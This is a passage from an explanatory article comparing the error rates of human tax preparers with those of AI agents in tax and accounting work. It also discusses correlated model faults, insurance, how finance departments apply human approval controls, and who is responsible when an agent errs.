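Sixteen of the 17 wrong refunds were too high, which would have pleased clients at first but could later lead to a bill and penalties from the IRS. In 12 of the 19 visits, the preparer left out income that wasn't on a wage statement, such as cash tips. In three of the ten visits where it was relevant, the preparer claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit for a child who didn't qualify. Preparers also made mistakes in all 19 visits of an earlier set, reported in 2006.

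These visits don't give an error rate for the whole profession, because GAO visited only chains with at least ten offices and no CPA or law firms. McTigue also reported broader data from IRS audits of returns for 2006 to 2009. An estimated 60% of returns by paid preparers contained an error that changed the tax or refund, compared with 50% of returns that people prepared themselves. Part of this gap may exist because people with more complex returns are more likely to pay for help.

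A newer study found similar problems. During the 2025 filing season, the nonprofit Center for Taxpayer Rights sent testers to uncredentialed preparers in six states. They made 53 visits, according to Thomson Reuters' *New report fuels calls to regulate uncredentialed tax preparers*. Journal of Accountancy's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* reports that the preparers often failed to ask about household members and income, and that some invented deductions. An agent that never asks who lives with the client makes the same mistake as many human preparers.

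Government advice can be unreliable too. Treasury inspectors did not get full assistance on 30 of 91 unannounced visits to IRS help centers, and the problems included inaccurate tax guidance (Bramwell, 2026, *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*).

These figures are a strong reason not to expect perfection from agents. Columbia DAPLab's best agent reached the right final outcome in 81.8% of its test cases, while only 11% of the preparers in the 2014 visits got the refund right. The two tests used different cases, and the agents worked with tidier material, so the figures don't show that an agent would do better than a storefront preparer. A fair comparison would give both the same undercover clients. But an agent with a substantial error rate could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise use the least qualified preparers.

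Training and regulation may also make people more accurate. Oregon has tested and educated paid preparers since the 1970s. In an analysis of 2001 returns, the odds that a return by an Oregon preparer was accurate were 72% higher than for a comparable return elsewhere. California also regulated preparers, with less strict requirements, but its returns were less likely to be accurate. Average human performance therefore depends a lot on which people an evaluator chooses.

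### What still differs when software makes the mistake

A client can complain about a human preparer, sue the firm or report it to the IRS, but this may achieve little. By January 2025, the IRS had imposed $66.5 million in civil penalties on preparers without credentials and collected only 18.85% of that amount, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Those penalties also go to the government, not the client. Someone who hires an established firm is more likely to be compensated, whether an employee or an agent made the error, because the firm has assets and a reputation to protect. People who prepare their own returns with a general-purpose chatbot have no preparer to hold responsible, and AI companies' terms of service usually limit what users can claim.

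A firm learns which of its junior staff struggle with partnerships or foreign income and assigns work accordingly. It can do the same with an agent if the agent's errors cluster on particular issues, but a model update may change the pattern without notice. This is one reason the FRC suggests retesting tools after updates. Human errors are not always easier to predict than an agent's, but the 2014 and 2025 visits found the same weak points, income without a wage statement and the client's family circumstances, so a reviewer would know where to look.

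Suppose a firm prepares 10,000 returns a year, and each wrong return costs $975. In one case, each return has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. In the other, there is a 1% chance each year that a shared fault makes every return wrong.

| | Independent errors | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong returns per year | 100 | 100 |
| Average loss per year | $97,500 | $97,500 |
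| Wrong returns in a very bad year | About 130 | 10,000 |
| Loss in a very bad year | About $127,000 | $9.75 million |

The firm could pay for the independent errors out of each year's income, but the shared fault might bankrupt it. A real fault would rarely affect every return, though the tax program that GPT-5.5 wrote did miscalculate every refund. Entrepreneur reports a smaller case from the Teramind executive who described the false refund emails. A mistake in a prompt put an 85% discount on an electronics company's flagship device, and more than 700 customers placed orders in the three hours before the company fixed the mistake.

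Conventional tax software can also contain a wrong formula, and people can share a misunderstanding. In the 2014 visits, four preparers made an error of exactly $654 and three made one of exactly $3,718, probably because they mishandled the same facts in the same way. But those preparers worked in separate offices, and others handled the facts differently. If one model prepared all the returns, the handling might vary much less.

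Many accounting firms carry insurance against claims for professional mistakes. An insurer can estimate the cost of independent errors from past claims and spread it over many firms. Faults in an AI model are harder to insure because hundreds of firms may use the same model and make claims in the same year. A new model also has no record of claims, and its predecessor's record may not apply. An insurer might therefore exclude such losses, cap its coverage of them or require human review, even if an AI agent makes fewer errors on average than the staff it replaces.

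### What finance departments do in 2026

Some companies already give agents a large share of the work. Jake Shuster, finance chief of the American healthcare company Garner Health, told CFO Upside that his team uses Claude for bank reconciliations, the monthly close, forecasts and performance dashboards. Garner has almost 750 employees but only four people in accounting and three in financial planning. Shuster considers their expertise essential because they have to know what a good result looks like and build that knowledge into the automated process.

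Garner shows that a company can organize its accounting this way. Shuster gave no error rates and did not say how much of Claude's work his accountants check, so the example doesn't show how reliable the results are. Garner is also privately owned, so its executives don't make the certifications that Sarbanes–Oxley requires. Shuster is preparing the company for that level of rigor, however, and has hired PwC as its auditor.

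Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of Aptitude Software, would want a person to approve every journal entry that AI prepares before he considered giving it more freedom. He would also want to be able to trace each result to the transaction and accounting rule behind it, and to reverse mistakes. If a number is wrong, he said, "it's still my name on the financial statements, not the AI vendor's." Aptitude sells software to finance departments, so it may benefit from demand for traceable systems, but Paqvalén applies the same standard to its own accounts.

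The two men's approaches may be closer than they look, since an accountant at Garner could still approve each entry Claude prepares. The main difference is whether people check individual entries or design a process and check its results. Approving every entry makes responsibility clearer, but it takes more time, and reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking carefully.

Other people CFO Upside interviewed would divide authority, much as companies already do among their staff. Quiambao recommends that the employees who configure an agent not also approve its accounting. Irina Berkon, finance chief of the blockchain company Metallicus, would let an agent prepare a payment but not approve it. For large or unusual payments, she would keep human approval or several independent authorizations. She doesn't count a second agent as an independent check if it has the same permissions or weaknesses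 as the first.

These arrangements settle who approves the work, but companies may still disagree about whom to blame when it goes wrong. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders who is responsible when AI makes a serious mistake. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter named the employee using the tool, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the AI vendor and about 10% were unsure.

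The survey asked managers in general for their opinions, so it doesn't show who would be legally liable. In tax and accounting, whoever signs the work usually answers to the authorities, but that doesn't settle who inside the firm should have caught the error. If the employee, the manager and the risk team each expect another to check the agent's work, it may go out unchecked.

### Unreliability, law, habit and professional interest

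Accountants have several reasons to resist handing work to agents, and only some of them would disappear if agents became more reliable.

| Reason | Evidence for it | Would a more reliable agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured unreliability | Even the best agents often make at least one important error on a whole return or month-end task | Yes |
| Law | A person must sign, and certain claims require a record of questions and answers | No, but review could take less time |
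| Habit | Older audit standards and methods assume that people do the work | Partly, once regulators and firms know how to evaluate agents |
| Professional interest | Accountants and software companies earn money from supervision and controls | No |

Agents are measurably unreliable enough today to justify reviewing complete returns and monthly closes. Paqvalén's approval rule is a reasonable response, and he presents it as a stage before more autonomy. A company that kept the rule after years of entries with almost no errors would need another justification.

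Neither the IRS's guidance nor the FRC's forbids accountants from using agents, and a CPA can sign a return that an agent has drafted. But the law makes the CPA responsible for the result, which makes unreliable work a burden to use. Even a perfectly accurate agent would have to record its sources, because the preparer, the executive or the auditor may have to show them to someone else.

The influence of habit on auditors' choice of tools is harder to measure. The FRC acknowledges that AI-based audit procedures can be difficult to compare with traditional ones, because AI may give weaker evidence about each item but cover every item. An auditor who rejects an AI tool because it makes some mistakes, and then checks only a small sample by hand, may be relying more on habit than on evidence.

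Professional interest also affects the debate over human preparers. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) supports a bill to give the IRS more oversight of preparers without credentials, who compete with AICPA members for clients. It also publishes the *Journal of Accountancy*, which covered the undercover visits. But GAO, which has no clients, has recommended since 2014 that Congress let the IRS set standards for all paid preparers, and the Oregon data give the idea some support. A claim needs closer examination when the group making it stands to gain, as AI companies do when they say their agents are ready to replace accountants.
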